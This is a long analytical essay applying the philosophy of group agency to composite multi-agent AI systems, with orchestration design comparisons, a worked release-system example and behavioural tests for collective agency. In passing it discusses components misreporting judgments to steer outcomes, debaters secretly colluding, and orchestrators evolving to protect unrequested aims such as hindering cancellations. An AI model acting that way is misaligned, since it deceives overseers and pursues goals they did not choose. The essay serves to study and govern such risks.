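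On Flanagan's reading, List and Pettit assume that group intentions are rational and conclude that some of them do not follow from the members' attitudes by any rule. Flanagan objects that nobody could identify such an intention. We can learn what a person intends by asking her, without knowing what her neurons are doing. But a group can't speak for itself, and its spokesperson is another individual who may be wrong about what the group intends. To find out, we need the members' votes and a rule that turns them into a group intention.

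This is also an objection to an analogy that Pettit uses. In passages from his 2014 paper that Flanagan quotes, Pettit argues that explaining a person's attitudes by her evidence captures something that would be hard to find among her neurons. He argues that the same reasoning supports treating groups as agents. Flanagan replies that the analogy fails because groups, unlike people, can't report their own attitudes.

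If every group intention we can identify comes from a rule, some of them will conflict with the group's beliefs. Flanagan accepts this and points out that we already tolerate such conflicts. Lawyers read a court's decision from the judges' votes on the outcome, even when the published reasons show majorities for premises that imply the opposite. Justice Felix Frankfurter, dissenting in a US Supreme Court case of this kind in 1949, complained that "conflicting minorities in combination bring to pass a result". Some minimal standards still apply, since we hesitate to ascribe any intention to a group whose majority preferences form a cycle. Flanagan concludes that group agency is not rational in the full sense in which individual agency is.

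Suppose a simple version of the release system takes a majority vote on every statement, and so accepts p and q but rejects r. Flanagan would say that the system intends to hold the change back and that this intention does not fit its beliefs. List and Pettit would say that a system that regularly worked like this was failing as an agent.

One reply is that the premise-based procedure is a rule and always gives intentions that fit the group's beliefs on the premises. Flanagan calls its results merely consistent, because the procedure settles every conflict in advance and so the group never considers which judgment to give up. Flanagan grants that a fixed vote on which judgment to revise would be a rule that also involves reflection. But courts and most other groups don't take such a vote, and it could itself end in a cycle.

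Courts are reluctant to vote again, but a company can build a composite that votes again whenever a program finds a conflict, with a tie-breaking rule in case the vote doesn't settle it. So even if Flanagan is right about existing groups, a composite can be designed to follow a rule and still reconsider its judgments.

The argument about testimony also applies less well to such a system. Flanagan allows that behaviour can reveal a person's anger, but thinks it can't reveal something as specific as a decision to prohibit the sale of a drug. A system that tries one replacement library after another, and rejects every change that relies on the old one, provides much more specific evidence. An outsider could reasonably infer g from this behaviour without knowing the premises, the votes or the rule.

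### What an inspector needs to see

The dispute about reduction matters in practice to anyone who has to check a composite. In the disputed profile, an inspector who asks each model whether the system should replace the payment library will receive three rejections. The system never uses the models' answers on g, so these rejections don't show that it lacks this goal, and persuading all three models to change their answers would make no difference.

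Whether the system accepts g depends on the components' answers on the premises. In the disputed profile each premise has exactly two supporters, so if any one of the six yes votes changed, the system would reject g. An inspector with the profile and the code could discover this quickly by rerunning the procedure with one answer changed at a time. The goal is irreducible in the sense that it can't be inferred from the components' attitudes to it, but someone with the right records can still identify it.

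Such records are hard to obtain for a firm, because managers form views they never write down and much of what settles a decision is said in conversation. A composite can store every report, every message between models, the program that combines the reports and each version of the log. In principle, then, a researcher could inspect both the components' full judgments and their organisation, which List and Pettit say together fix a group's attitudes.

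The records may still not be enough. If the three reports go to a fourth model instead of a vote-counting program, the decision rule lies somewhere in that model's learned parameters. The inspector can run the model again on the same reports but has no short formula to read, and the result may vary between runs. The profile also contains only what the models reported, which may differ from what they judged. If B has misreported p, the records will correctly explain why the system held the change back, but they won't show that B judged the tests adequate. For that, the inspector needs evidence about B itself, so Moen's advice to look at the individual level still applies.

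### Who answers for what a composite does

List draws conclusions from group agency for law and ethics, particularly about responsibility gaps. These occur when an agent that nobody treats as responsible does harm for which a person would have been responsible, and no one else is fully responsible for it. One of his examples, from Pettit, is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, but the law did not treat the company as a responsible agent, and it held no individual responsible to a degree that seemed adequate.

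People can be responsible for what a group or an AI system does if they carry out the action, authorise it or design the system. Suppose the release system replaces the payment library and the new one loses customers' money. An engineer designed the voting rule and a manager authorised its use, but both may have been careful, and none of the components accepted the goal. List thinks that in such cases the combined responsibility of everyone involved may be less than the harm seems to call for.

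List does not conclude that the system must therefore be responsible. A hurricane isn't responsible for the damage it causes, and an animal can be an agent without being responsible for anything. To be fit to be held responsible, an agent must be able to make moral judgments about its options and respond to them, have access to the information it needs, and control its choice. A well-organised company may meet these conditions, for instance through an ethics committee whose judgments affect what it does. He sees no reason in principle why an AI system could not.

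List therefore proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems themselves are fit to be held responsible or legal representatives take on full responsibility for them. Where a system can't be a moral agent, its owners or operators might be strictly liable, meaning they would pay for any harm it causes even if they had done nothing wrong. List also supports Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka's idea of an "ethical black box", which would record a system's sensor data and internal states as a flight recorder does. In a composite system, it would have to record the answers on the premises as well as the final decision.

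*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a published comment on List's paper, rejects his condition, arguing that requiring moral agency is too demanding. Moral AI may prove impossible to build, and waiting for it could lead to deaths if a medical system already diagnoses patients more accurately than doctors do. Regulators can check how well such a system performs and take it off the market if it becomes dangerous. The comment also describes AI that can reason at all as largely conceptual, which is out of date, but the medical argument does not depend on this description.

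The comment objects to strict liability because it makes people pay for harms for which, by List's own account, they are not fully responsible. Some members of a company have accepted legal responsibility as part of their position, but according to the comment, nobody has done so for an AI system. Unlike the single systems that List and the comment mostly discuss, a composite has members, but they are models, which cannot pay compensation. So the objection applies to composites too.

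The comment suggests no-fault insurance for medical AI, which would compensate patients without blaming anyone. This would meet the victims' needs, but it would not by itself address List's worry that companies will delegate risky decisions to AI to escape liability. The comment's most plausible version of strict liability does more to address this worry, because it applies existing corporate law. The people who have agreed to answer for a company would also answer for what its AI produces. The software company would then be liable for a botched library replacement whether or not the release system counted as an agent.

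## Which orchestration designs could give an AI system its own goals

Companies usually choose how to connect several models based on speed, cost or accuracy. That choice also affects whether the composite can have an irreducible goal, meaning one that nobody can infer from the components' attitudes to that goal. *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, by Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, lists several forms of orchestration, including independent parallel agents, centralised and decentralised coordination, debate, markets and mixtures of these. Most of them implement a decision procedure that the theory of group agency already covers, so researchers can work out in advance what kind of goals each could produce.

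### Designs in which one component decides

In the planner design, one model, the planner, splits a request into tasks, sends them to other models and reads their results. The other models see only their own tasks. The planner is the fixed decider because it chooses what happens next and when the work is finished. If the planner's goal is to replace the payment library, that is also the system's goal.

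Pettit finds the same arrangement in Thomas Hobbes, who thought that a company of merchants or a state could act through a single spokesperson. The spokesperson sets the group's aims and beliefs and hands out the tasks. He or she can direct every step, or set up routines and intervene only when something goes wrong. Pettit suspects that the result may be just one individual, the dictator, who has gained power because others carry out his or her wishes, rather than a group agent.

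*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) gives a different description of a similar system, in which a planner, an executor and a reviewer develop code together. None of the three has an objective it would pursue against the others, so the paper treats the whole system as the smallest unit that acts independently. On either description, an inspector who wants to know the system's goal should start with the planner.

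A judged debate also lets one model make the final decision. Two or more models argue for different answers and reply to each other for several rounds, and then a judge model reads the transcript and rules. The debaters may have been told which side to take, so perhaps none accepts g, the goal of replacing the library. But a judge that rules in favour of g accepts it, and the system's goal is then the judge's. The debaters can still greatly influence the ruling, because the judge may know only what they tell it. The rulings are also only as consistent as the judge. If a new copy of the judge hears each question with a separate transcript, the rulings on the premises may be inconsistent with the ruling on g.

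### Designs in which the components vote

In a final vote, every model answers the same question independently, and a program counts the answers and discards everything else. This is the conclusion-based procedure. Hyland and colleagues note that voting can improve results even when the models are identical. Under this procedure, the system can adopt a goal only if most of its components accept it. The system has no goals between votes, so if it pursues the same goal after the next vote, that is because most of its components still favour it.

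With logged votes, the models vote on each sub-question, and the program writes each majority verdict to a shared memory that later components read. The verdicts persist, but they can contradict each other. In the disputed profile for the payment library, the log would contain a yes for a (the library is a serious risk), b (a replacement would work) and c (the company can tolerate the disruption), but a no for the goal, g. Depending on which entries its components read, the system could work for and against the same goal in one week, and it would be hard to say that it had either aim.

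### Designs in which a program derives or repairs the decision

In a specialist pipeline, each model receives only the material for its own question and returns one answer. A program then applies a fixed rule to the answers. This is the premise-based procedure with the premises divided among the models. Each decision is consistent with its premises, and the program can derive a goal that no specialist has considered. Without a log, however, each run starts with no record of earlier ones.

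With a repair solver, every model first judges every statement. The solver, a program that searches for answers satisfying a list of constraints, then returns the consistent set of judgments closest to those of the models. This is the distance-based rule. Whether the solver can adopt g when every model rejects g depends on how it measures distance.

In the disputed profile, accepting a, b, c and g produces six disagreements, because each model rejects one premise and g. Copying any one model's judgments produces only four, so the solver rejects g. With any number of models, the solver rejects g if every model does, as long as g requires every premise and all disagreements count equally. This is because the solver can always reduce the total by giving up g together with a premise that some model rejects.

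But suppose a disagreement about g counts only a quarter as much as one about a premise. The total disagreement is then 3.75 for accepting everything and still 4 for copying a model, so the solver adopts g although all three models reject it. This happens whenever the weight of g is below one third. It can also happen with equal weights if the agenda contains, for each premise, three further statements that are true exactly when that premise is. Rejecting a premise then means rejecting four statements, and the totals become 15 for accepting everything and 16 for copying a model. An engineer might add such statements to make the log more detailed.

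A commitment loop compares each new vote with the log and sends conflicts back for revision, as in Pettit's feedback procedure. Pettit mentions that a committee could check for conflicts and ask the members to reconsider, recommend or dictate a revision, or list the consistent combinations in advance and let the members choose one.

These versions have quite different results for a composite. If the models choose from a list and each picks its own judgments, g can't win when all of them reject it. If they revise the log together, they may keep the premises and so accept g as the system's goal, even though each of them rejected it in the vote. If one checking model decides every revision, the system's goals gradually become that model's goals, which makes the loop another form of the planner design.

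The loop produces consistency only when the revision succeeds. Pettit says members who refuse to revise anything would fail as a group and might have to dissolve it. A software system would more likely reach a time limit and fall back on a default. Whoever wrote the default would then have made the decision.

### Agents with no common decision

Some agents only trade, negotiate or exchange messages. Each one sees prices or posts, acts for its own user, and reacts to what the others do. Hyland and colleagues mention Moltbook, a social network where AI agents write to one another with little human oversight. Lee and colleagues argue that agents scattered across the open internet, with no shared rules or way to settle disputes, don't even form a society.

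Such agents can still produce stable patterns. In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) describe an electricity grid scenario in which trading agents copy one another and tacitly collude in the energy market. High prices might outlast any particular agent. But the traders are more like pedestrians jamming a street than like a firm, because each trader's own aim may be enough to explain the prices, and the traders have no procedure for deciding what to do as a group if the market closed.

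### The designs compared

The answers below are derived from the theory of group agency and judgment aggregation, not from measurements. They assume that each component's reported judgment matches its actual one and that the program works as described. Real systems can combine several of these designs.

| Design | Procedure | Is consistency secured? | Can it adopt a goal no component holds? | Does the goal persist? | Does it reduce to one component's goal? |
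|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Fixed decider | As far as the planner is consistent | No | While the planner keeps it | Yes, the planner's |
| Final vote | Conclusion-based | On a single question only | No | No | No, it depends on the majority |
| Logged votes | Majority vote on every statement | No | Only if a later step derives it from the log | As long as the log does | No |
| Specialist pipeline | Premise-based, with specialists | Within each decision | Yes | Only with a log | No |
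| Judged debate | Deliberation, then a fixed decider | As far as the judge is consistent | No, since the judge accepts it | Only if the system stores the ruling | Yes, the judge's |
| Repair solver | Distance-based | Yes, for the constraints it receives | Sometimes, depending on the weights | Only if earlier results become constraints | Not to that of any fixed component |
| Commitment loop | Feedback | Yes, if every revision succeeds | Yes | Yes | No, unless one component makes all the revisions |
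| Open interaction | None | No | It adopts no common goal | Patterns may persist | Each agent keeps its own |

Storage makes a large difference. A specialist pipeline without a log can reach a verdict that no component holds, but that verdict has no effect on what the pipeline does later. Adding a log and a program that consults it gives the pipeline much of what the commitment loop has, even without a vote.

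### The release system over three decisions

Suppose that the software company rebuilds its release system in this way. Model A reads security reports and lists the libraries that each change uses. Model B runs tests, on changes and on possible replacement libraries. Model C checks whether the tests cover a change and manages the schedule. None of them sees the log or the other models' answers. The orchestrator is an ordinary program with three rules:

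1. Adopt g if and only if a, b and c are all true.
2. Release every change that the tests cover and that passes them, unless it conflicts with a goal in the log.
3. If a step towards a logged goal fails, ask the specialists about the premises again. If the premises still hold, try another step. If one of them does not, drop the goal.

| Decision | What the specialists report | What the log contains | Result |
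|---|---|---|---|
| Monday: should the system replace the payment library? | A: the library is a serious risk. B: a replacement would work. C: the company can afford the disruption. | Nothing about the library | The program derives g and records a, b, c and g |
| Wednesday: should a change that adds discount codes go live? | A: it uses the old payment library. B: the tests pass. C: the tests cover it. | a, b, c and g | The program holds the change back until a developer rewrites it |
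| Friday: what should happen now that the first replacement can't process refunds? | A: the library is still a risk. B: a second replacement handles refunds. C: the extra two days are affordable. | a, b, c, g and Wednesday's decision | The program keeps g and switches to the second replacement |

On Monday, the system adopts a goal, g, on which no component has a view. On Wednesday, it decides not to let a change go live. The specialists' reports alone don't explain that decision, since B and C reported in favour of the change and A only listed the libraries it uses, but g does. An engineer could find g in the log, but none of the specialists could say why the change didn't go live.

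Friday's decision shows some of the flexibility of Pettit's table-top robot, because the system finds another route to the goal when the chosen one fails. If the company had replaced B with a newer model on Thursday, the result would have been the same, provided the new model ran the tests equally well, because B never held the goal.

Without the log, Monday's verdict would have had no effect on Wednesday, and the discount codes would have gone live. After Friday's failure, the program would have had no instruction to look for a second replacement. The log also has to contain the premises, so the program can drop g if one of them turns out to be false.

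Any specialist could have prevented the goal on Monday by giving a different answer, but by Wednesday none of them could end it, because the program asks about the premises again only when a step fails. If C learned on Thursday that the disruption had become too expensive, it could not report this. The company could fix that by letting specialists send corrections at any time, or by having the program ask about every premise once a week. Such details of the orchestration determine how easily the system can drop a goal.

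### Pettit's five elements in a composite

Pettit's five elements are purposive flexibility, individual acquiescence, an authorised voice, a constructed voice and a capacity for commitment. Pettit uses "group agency" for something that humans exercise together, so some of the elements need adapting before they can apply to a composite AI system.

| Element | In a human group | Possible counterpart in a composite |
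|---|---|---|
| Purposive flexibility | The group pursues its goals in varied circumstances | The orchestrator tries another route when one fails |
| Individual acquiescence | Members knowingly go along with their parts | Components carry out instructions |
| Authorised voice | Members let some voice settle what the group thinks | Scripts and components act on the log |
| Constructed voice | Members form that voice from their own views and remove contradictions | A rule, solver or revision step turns reports into log entries |
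| Capacity for commitment | The group can bind itself through what it says | The program keeps an entry until certain conditions are met |

Acquiescence is the requirement that most clearly presupposes human members. Pettit requires a member to at least foresee that following instructions will contribute to what the group does. Specialist A has no information about g and doesn't foresee this, so by this standard it isn't a member of the release system. But since Pettit accepts ant colonies as agents, a composite without acquiescence could still be an agent, though not a group agent of the human kind.

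An authorised voice also depends on people in Pettit's account. When a spokesperson announces that the group intends something, the announcement creates the intention, because the members have agreed to act on what the spokesperson says. An AI system's components need not agree to anything, but one can still ask which statements the rest of the system acts on.

Suppose the company adds a chat model to answer engineers' questions about the release system, and one answer says that the system has no plans to replace the payment library. If nothing copies this answer into the log, work on replacing the library continues and the answer was wrong. If the orchestrator treats the chat model's answers as instructions and updates the log, the system drops that goal. The chat model is the system's voice in Pettit's sense only in the second case. An inspector therefore needs to know whether the component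 that answers people's questions also controls what the system does.

Some goals may also be missing from the log. Pettit points out that a group whose voice endorses both "p" and "if p, then q" will normally act as if q were true, even if no one has said so. A program that searches the log for the word "library" could miss a goal that follows only from several entries combined.

Pettit distinguishes a voice that a group constructs from one that it takes ready-made from a dictator or a majority count. A constructed voice departs from the members' views on at least some issues and reflects a choice among several consistent positions. The planner, the final vote and the judged debate all supply a ready-made voice. The specialist pipeline's answer on g can differ from the answers its components would give, but its rule leaves no choice among positions. Only a commitment loop in which the components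 decide together what to revise has both features, so it is the closest of the eight designs to Pettit's group agents.

Someone who merely reports an intention and then acts differently can excuse this by saying that they misread their own mind or that they changed it. Pettit calls a statement an avowal when the speaker gives up the first excuse, and a pledge when the speaker gives up both. A group cannot misread intentions that its voice creates, so its statements are always avowals. It can also pledge an intention if it expects to gain enough from being trusted, but it can't pledge a belief, because beliefs have to follow the evidence.

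The release system could imitate a pledge by locking the entry for g until a set date, so that outside suppliers could rely on it. Locking a, b and c would be a mistake, because these are beliefs and the evidence for them may change. Even locking g is risky if the system can't judge when an exception is justified. Pettit thinks a group agent might form without this fifth element, so a composite that never makes promises could still be one.

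### Planned and unplanned group agents

Townsend, a critic of Pettit's theory, quotes him as saying that group agents are "made, not born". Pettit rejects as mysterious what he calls animation theory, the view that some higher force brings a group to life as a single agent. In his view, human groups become agents because people organise themselves, and he assumes that people can't form a group agent through automatic reactions, the way birds form a flock. His reason is that we regard anything we do for a group as an action someone could, in principle, hold us responsible for.

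Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond worry about a group agent that nobody set out to make, and their behavioural test for agency doesn't depend on how a group came about. Their examples of leaderless groups that we might see as one agent are an improvising jazz ensemble, a school of fish avoiding a predator, and a market whose buyers and sellers don't even want the same things. Pettit would count such a group as an agent only if it had an organisation that settled what it would do in other circumstances.

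Jørgensen and colleagues cite two earlier reports to support their worry about unplanned agents. One of them, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), shares an author with their paper, so it isn't a fully independent source. It discusses swarms of simple robots, modelled on termites, that build large structures without central coordination. But it reported no known cases, as of February 2025, of collective agency among advanced AI agents, such as those based on language models. The robots are also a weak example of unplanned agency, since their engineers meant them to build.

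The other report, Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), supports the worry less directly. Drexler objects to picturing advanced AI as a mind inside a rational agent. He prefers to look at how people develop AI systems and at the services those systems provide by performing tasks. EA Forum's *Comprehensive AI Services* explains that, on this approach, agency is one optional capability of such services. In a later essay, *"Reframing Superintelligence" + LLMs + 4 years*, Drexler writes that the report's model still fits well, although language models have developed in ways he didn't anticipate. An unplanned agent could form in a world of services, but Drexler's main point is that general capability doesn't require such an agent.

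The disagreement with Pettit is smaller than it seems. His argument that people can't form a group agent by accident depends on their being responsible for what they do. Language models that carry out narrow instructions may not be responsible for anything, so his argument doesn't rule out systems built from such models becoming agents by accident.

Something still has to organise the components. Pettit says that agents typically pursue their goals because of selection or design, and ant colonies have a long history of natural selection behind them. Composites could acquire unplanned goals in at least three ways:

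- **Engineers design the procedure but not the goal.** If the release system's scheduler could propose new goals and write the conditions for adopting them, the company would have built the agent deliberately and its goals would still surprise everyone.
- **A company selects for results.** Suppose that a model writes ten versions of the orchestrator each month, and the company keeps the one that brings in the most revenue. After a few years, the surviving version might store and protect an aim such as making subscriptions hard to cancel, although nobody asked for it.
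- **Agents organise themselves.** If agents on a network like Moltbook began to keep a shared list of decisions and check their plans against it, open interaction would turn into a commitment loop. The agents would have made the group agent much as Pettit says people do, but no human would have planned it.

These possibilities give practical importance to Townsend's question of who makes group agents. They are harder to rule out when several companies' agents work together. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026) sorts deployments into three tiers by how much governance the agents share. In the simplest tier, one organisation governs every agent and can reach the whole system. In the other two, failures can arise from interactions that no single organisation's controls can reach. A goal could arise in the same way if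 one company owned the rule that derives it and another owned the log that stores it.

Darius and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that no software agents yet set their own goals without an overall goal from their developers. This doesn't rule out unplanned goals in a composite. In the trace above, the company's overall goal was to release good software, and the system derived the goal of replacing the payment library while pursuing it. If a component had written the rule for g, the developers would have had the same overall goal but wouldn't have chosen g.

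### Composites of bounded agents

Hyland and colleagues propose building AI systems from several deliberately limited agents. An agent is bounded relative to a set of goals if limits on its information, design, resources or permitted actions prevent it from achieving all those goals perfectly and without cost. For example, a calculator is hardly bounded for arithmetic but severely bounded for proving theorems.

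The limits also apply to the connections between agents. Each component should have a defined scope, with records of what it received and what it did. For example, an office assistant shouldn't let a single agent read private data, browse untrusted websites and send messages to outsiders, because an attacker could combine these powers to steal the data. Hyland and colleagues would likewise separate planning from execution, and proposals from approval. They accept that such a system may be less generally capable for the same computing power.

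Hyland and colleagues recognise that an orchestrator with full information and authority would recreate the single powerful model they want to avoid. They therefore suggest orchestrators that may only assign tasks, several independent orchestrators that check one another, and rules that leave critical decisions to people. These measures seem a good answer to the danger that one component takes over. In the planner and judged-debate designs, where the system's goal is one component's goal, they reduce what that component can do to pursue it.

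But limiting the components also makes a system more like the specialist pipeline, which can have a goal that no component holds. Hyland and colleagues argue that narrow agents are less likely to scheme or have hidden goals, and that builders can verify each against a limited contract. All three specialists in the trace would pass such a check, because each answers its own question correctly, uses only the data it should, and has no hidden goal. The check would not reveal g, because g comes from the rule and the log.

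Hyland and colleagues consider the objection that a system of bounded agents may be harder to predict than a single model. They reply that people can read the messages between agents more easily than the internal activity of a large model, so the system may be easier to govern even if it isn't easier to understand in detail. This reply is convincing for the release system, because g is an entry in a log, but less convincing if the final rule is a language model or if the agents can communicate through channels that the log doesn't cover.

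The position paper *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent* relies heavily on comparisons with firms, markets and organisms. These comparisons support the claim that limited parts can achieve a great deal together, but firms are also List and Pettit's main example of group agents with goals of their own. A company that adopts the proposal should therefore test both the parts and the whole system, including the log and the rules that act on it.

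### Votes on every issue or guaranteed consistency

A company could prevent its system from adopting a goal that most of the system's components reject by requiring it to follow their majority vote on every issue, including its goals. But by List and Pettit's theorem, the system could then be inconsistent whenever the issues are connected as they are in the release rule. If the company requires consistency instead, the system must sometimes depart from the majority vote, which makes irreducible goals possible.

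A compromise is to treat a derived goal as a proposal. When the program derives g from the premises, it asks the components to vote on g before anyone acts on it. If they reject g, the system leaves the question open and passes the conflict to a person. The system temporarily lacks completeness, but the contradiction serves as a warning. If every profile were equally likely, most of the components would reject g in about two thirds of the cases in which the program derived it, so the company's staff would have many conflicts to settle. This design also wouldn't suit urgent decisions, such as whether to shut down a payment server during an attack.

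It would also make the specialists less narrow than Hyland and colleagues recommend, because A, B and C would need to see the company's rule and one another's answers to vote sensibly on g. A specialist that knows how the system uses its answer can also misreport that answer to get the result it prefers.

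## Testing whether a multi-agent system behaves as one agent

The software company can read the orchestrator's code to work out how its release system makes decisions. If a language model applied the final rule, or if several companies owned the agents and kept their code secret, the company would instead have to judge from behaviour whether the agents act as one. Jørgensen and colleagues propose that an investigator describe the system both as many separate decision-makers and as a single agent with a goal, then check whether the simpler, single-agent description still makes correct predictions after someone changes part of the system.

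### Decisions, policies and utilities

Both descriptions are causal games, which are diagrams with arrows showing which variables affect which. Some variables are chance events, such as whether a test fails, and others are decisions, such as whether model B reports the failure. Each agent has a utility, which scores the possible outcomes.

The framework distinguishes what B does from B's policy, which is the rule that links what B reads to what it reports. B can report a failure on Monday and none on Tuesday without changing its policy, because the tests came out differently. But its policy changes if the company starts rerunning every test and B responds by reporting only the failures that a rerun would miss.

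A rationality relation specifies which policies would be rational for an agent with a given utility in a given context, meaning everyone else's policies and how the environment works. Jørgensen and colleagues mostly use best response, which selects the policies with the highest expected utility in that context. A decision-maker counts as an agent with a certain utility if its policy is a best response in every context, including contexts that never arise. For example, a model that releases only sound changes might value soundness or just follow a habit. An investigator can tell these apart by altering the environment so that the habit would let faulty changes through.

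### Matching the two descriptions

To compare the descriptions, the investigator needs two translations. The first, τ, translates outcomes in the detailed description into outcomes in the simple one. For example, it might translate three reports and a script's action into "the system held the change back". The second, ω, translates interventions, such as giving B a new policy. Some parts of the detailed description may have no counterpart in the simple one.

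The simple description is a valid abstraction if these two routes always lead to the same result:

1. Intervene in the detailed model, then translate the outcome.
2. Translate the intervention, then make it in the simple model.

In symbols, let L be the detailed (low-level) model with variables V, let H be the simple (high-level) model with variables W, and let y be any intervention on L that ω can translate. The condition is:

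P_L(τ(V); y) = P_H(W; ω(y))

P stands for the probabilities of the outcomes after the intervention. The condition also applies when there is no intervention, so the simple model has to describe normal behaviour correctly. If the agents could settle into several equilibria, the two models must agree on all of them. Jørgensen and colleagues call an abstraction strong if every intervention on the simple model corresponds to some intervention on the detailed one.

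Agents that share a goal can still fail this test. In a version of Jørgensen and colleagues' example, two AI models each choose a file format. Each gets a utility of 2 if both choose the new format, 1 if both choose the old one, and 0 if their choices differ. Once both use the old format, neither gains by switching alone, so they can get stuck there. A single agent choosing both formats would always pick the new one. The condition fails because the detailed model, which treats the pair as two agents, has two equilibria, while the simple model, which treats them as one, has only one. If each AI model instead chose as though the other would adapt to its choice, both would pick the new format and the pair would pass the test.

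### The actor and the critic

An actor-critic system passes the test even though neither the actor nor the critic aims at the reward. Suppose the system controls a robot that turns left or right and ends up in a kitchen or a hall, where it may find a reward. The robot reaches the hall 30% of the time if it turns left and 60% of the time if it turns right. The critic's utility increases as the squared error of its predictions decreases, and the actor's utility is the critic's prediction for the turn the actor takes.

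| | Original rewards | Rewards swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a reward in the kitchen | 20% | 90% |
| Chance of a reward in the hall | 90% | 20% |
| Critic's prediction for left | 41% | 69% |
| Critic's prediction for right | 62% | 48% |
| Actor's choice | right | left |

The critic's best response is to predict the true chances. With the original rewards, the chance of a reward for turning left is 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 90% = 41%. The actor then picks the turn with the higher prediction, which is also the one more likely to be rewarded. A single agent that wanted the reward would make the same choice, before and after someone swapped the rewards. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the choices match for any probabilities, so the one-agent model is a strong abstraction.

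This solves a puzzle about incentives. An established method for reading incentives off such diagrams suggests that neither part has an incentive to influence which room the robot reaches. The critic's only objective is to predict accurately, and the actor's score depends only on its turn and the critic's predictions. Yet the system as a whole seems to have such an incentive, and in the one-agent model it does, because the room affects the reward.

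But the one-agent model has no counterpart for the critic, so the proof does not cover interventions on the critic. If an engineer retrained the critic to predict battery life, the pair would start to pursue battery life, and the one-agent model, which has reward as its goal, would make wrong predictions.

### Empty goals and fixed policies

If any utility function is allowed, everything counts as an agent. A constant utility function gives every outcome the same value, so every policy maximizes it. A broken sensor would then count as an agent, as would a script that approves every change. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) point out in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that a rock could likewise have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. No behavior could prove such descriptions wrong, because they predict nothing.

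Jørgensen and colleagues therefore define a non-trivial agent as one that changes its policy between at least two contexts. This excludes the script that approves everything but still allows some empty goals. A component that changed its policy haphazardly, for example, would count as a non-trivial agent with a constant utility. The investigator also needs to choose a utility that rules out some behaviour, and should do so before seeing the results.

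Their Proposition 16 gives conditions under which components cannot form a non-trivial agent:

- The simple model is a strong abstraction of the detailed one.
- The simple model keeps different inputs apart. If two situations differ in the information that feeds into the supposed agent's decision, they also differ in the simple model.
- Each component that makes up the supposed agent has a fixed policy, which no change elsewhere in the system alters.

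The proof compares any two contexts for the supposed agent. Because the abstraction is strong, an investigator can produce both by intervening in the detailed system. The components keep the same policies, so they respond to the same inputs in the same way. The simple model keeps those inputs separate, so the supposed agent also has the same policy in both contexts. Its policy is therefore the same in every context, which makes the agent trivial.

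The condition on inputs prevents a change in inputs from being mistaken for a change in policy. Suppose a component stops work after a critical fault report and continues after a minor one, but the simple model records both only as "a fault report". If the share of critical reports rises from 10% to 90%, the system will seem to have switched from mostly continuing to mostly stopping, although the component's policy has not changed.

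The proof also needs an assumption that Jørgensen and colleagues do not list, which is that the simple model includes everything the components read. Suppose B always recommends whichever library passes its tests. If the simple model omits the test results, B appears to adopt a new policy each time those results change its recommendation.

A language model's parameters usually stay fixed while it works, so its policy is fixed if the diagram includes every message and log entry as an input. Proposition 16 then implies that a group of such models cannot form a non-trivial agent, however flexibly they pursue a goal. If the diagram leaves out the messages, the same models may count as forming one. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest using the proposition to check that AI debaters who are supposed to oppose each other are not secretly working together. For this check, the diagram would have to include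 every channel through which the debaters could influence each other.

### Five countries and a thousand voters

Exact matches are rare outside small examples, so Jørgensen and colleagues also measure how good an approximate match is. They simulate five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, and each country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen's utility is aq − bq² − dQ², where q is their country's pollution, Q is the total for all five, and a, b and d differ between citizens. The interventions lower a for some citizens, as a tax or an advocacy campaign might.

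In the detailed model, all 1,000 citizens respond to one another until they reach an equilibrium. The simple model has only five agents, the countries, each with a utility of the same form as a citizen's. A neural network learns from 1,000 interventions how changes in the citizens' preferences translate into changes in the countries' preferences. It then predicts each country's pollution after 500 new interventions. The baseline prediction is always the country's pollution level with no intervention.

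The simulation compares three voting mechanisms:

- **Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG):** citizens report their utilities, and the country chooses the pollution level with the highest total. Payments between citizens make it in everyone's interest to report truthfully.
- **Median:** each citizen votes for a level, and the country adopts the middle one.
- **Random dictator:** the country picks one citizen at random and follows that citizen's preferences.

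| Mechanism | Reduction in error | Error of the baseline | Error of the one-agent-per-country model |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 95.0% | 1.254 | 0.062 |
| Median | 88.6% | 1.248 | 0.142 |
| Random dictator | −9.3% | 4.645 | 5.077 |

The errors are average absolute errors in predicted pollution, summed over the five countries. With VCG voting, describing each country as one agent is exact, because a sum of citizens' utilities has the same form as a country's utility. The remaining error arises because the network has not learned the translation perfectly. The median result is more informative because no formula guarantees a match in that case, yet treating each country as an agent still removes most of the error.

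The random dictator scores poorly because the network can't predict which citizen the country will pick. If each country followed the same citizen every time, its behaviour would exactly fit the utility of a single agent, that citizen. A composite in which one planner makes all the decisions could therefore get an excellent score.

Jørgensen and colleagues present the simulation as a proof of concept. It models citizens with equations, computes their best responses exactly, and uses no language models. Each country also votes on only one number, so there are no linked propositions and the discursive dilemma cannot arise.

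The test measures collective agency, but not whether that agency can be reduced to the members' attitudes. The VCG countries score highest, yet each country's goal is the sum of its citizens' utilities and can be calculated from them. An investigator who finds a utility function that predicts the whole system still has to compare it with the components' own attitudes.

### Whether a goal depends on the observer

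Researchers also try to measure how far a single AI system pursues a goal. Matt MacDermott and colleagues proposed that a decision is directed at a goal to the extent that we can predict it well by assuming it optimises for that goal. In their example, assuming that a mouse in a maze wants cheese helps predict its moves if it keeps heading for the cheese, but not if it wanders at random.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One of its objections concerns how precisely to describe the goal. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and all three goals may lead to the same moves. The release system raises the same problem. Its behaviour so far may fit "replace the payment library", "replace every old library" and "replace the payment library unless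 it takes more than a month's work". An investigator can separate these goals with further interventions, such as adding a second old library, but there will always be finer distinctions left to test.

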